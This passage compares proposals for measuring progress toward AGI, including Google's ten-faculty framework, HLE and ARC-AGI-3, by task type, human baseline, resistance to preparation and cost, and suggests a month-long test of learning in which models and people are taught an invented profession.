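*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* is more specific about how to test a system. It lists ten abilities, or "faculties": perception, generation of speech and other outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, knowledge of one's own thinking, self-control and planning, problem solving, and social understanding. Testers give the system and a large sample of adults the same private tasks, and an independent party checks the tasks and the results. The result is a profile showing what percentage of the adults the system outperformed on each faculty.

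Google's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* cites HLE as a useful test of problem solving, one of the ten faculties in its framework. It finds large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, social understanding and knowledge of one's own thinking. Google launched the framework together with a public contest to fill those gaps. The framework has no model scores yet.

Most adults would not meet this standard, because they would fall below the median in at least one of the ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 (0.5¹⁰) would be above the median in all of them. The real share is larger because human abilities correlate. A system that met the standard would be more evenly capable than a typical adult.

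The framework also tests the whole system, including any built-in tools. This avoids much of the dispute over setups on ARC-AGI-3, but its creators admit the awkward result that the same model counts as more intelligent when someone gives it better software. A file of notes that came with the system could count as memory under this framework, whereas the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues would treat it as a way around poor memory.

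### How the proposals compare with HLE

| Measure | What it samples | Human reference | Resistance to preparation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | Academic questions with short answers | No measured score | Weak, since the questions are public | Low, since a model marks the answers |
| Ten-domain AGI score | Tasks adapted from psychological tests | A well-educated adult, by definition | Moderate, since graders can write new tasks | Mostly graders' time |
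| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games without instructions | Action counts from about 500 people | Good against memorising, weaker against practice on similar games | $19,000 to $26,000 for GPT-6 Astra's best runs |
| Demand scales | Questions from existing benchmarks | People check some ratings but set no passing score | Weak, though the scales flag unusual questions | Low, especially with a small set of questions |
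| Levels of AGI and cognitive framework | A wide range of tasks, or ten faculties | Percentiles of skilled adults, or of adults in general | Strong if the tasks stay private | High, since many tests don't exist yet |

Testers could combine these approaches by rating the demands of new private tasks, giving the tasks to people and models, and publishing a profile for each system with and without its developer's own software. Testing people can cost less than testing models. The ARC Prize Foundation paid its 486 participants $115 to $140 per session. If each participant came once, the total was about $56,000 to $68,000 before bonuses, less than the cost of three runs of GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on the standard setup.

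Learning over weeks is harder to test. A game in ARC-AGI-3 takes a person several minutes, and most of the memory tasks in the ten-domain score go back no more than a few days. A better test might teach models and people the rules of an invented profession, such as inspecting a kind of machine that doesn't exist. Both would practise on some cases, get corrections, and return a month later for harder ones. The organisers would need a new profession for each round, because a developer that had seen the old one could train its next model on it.
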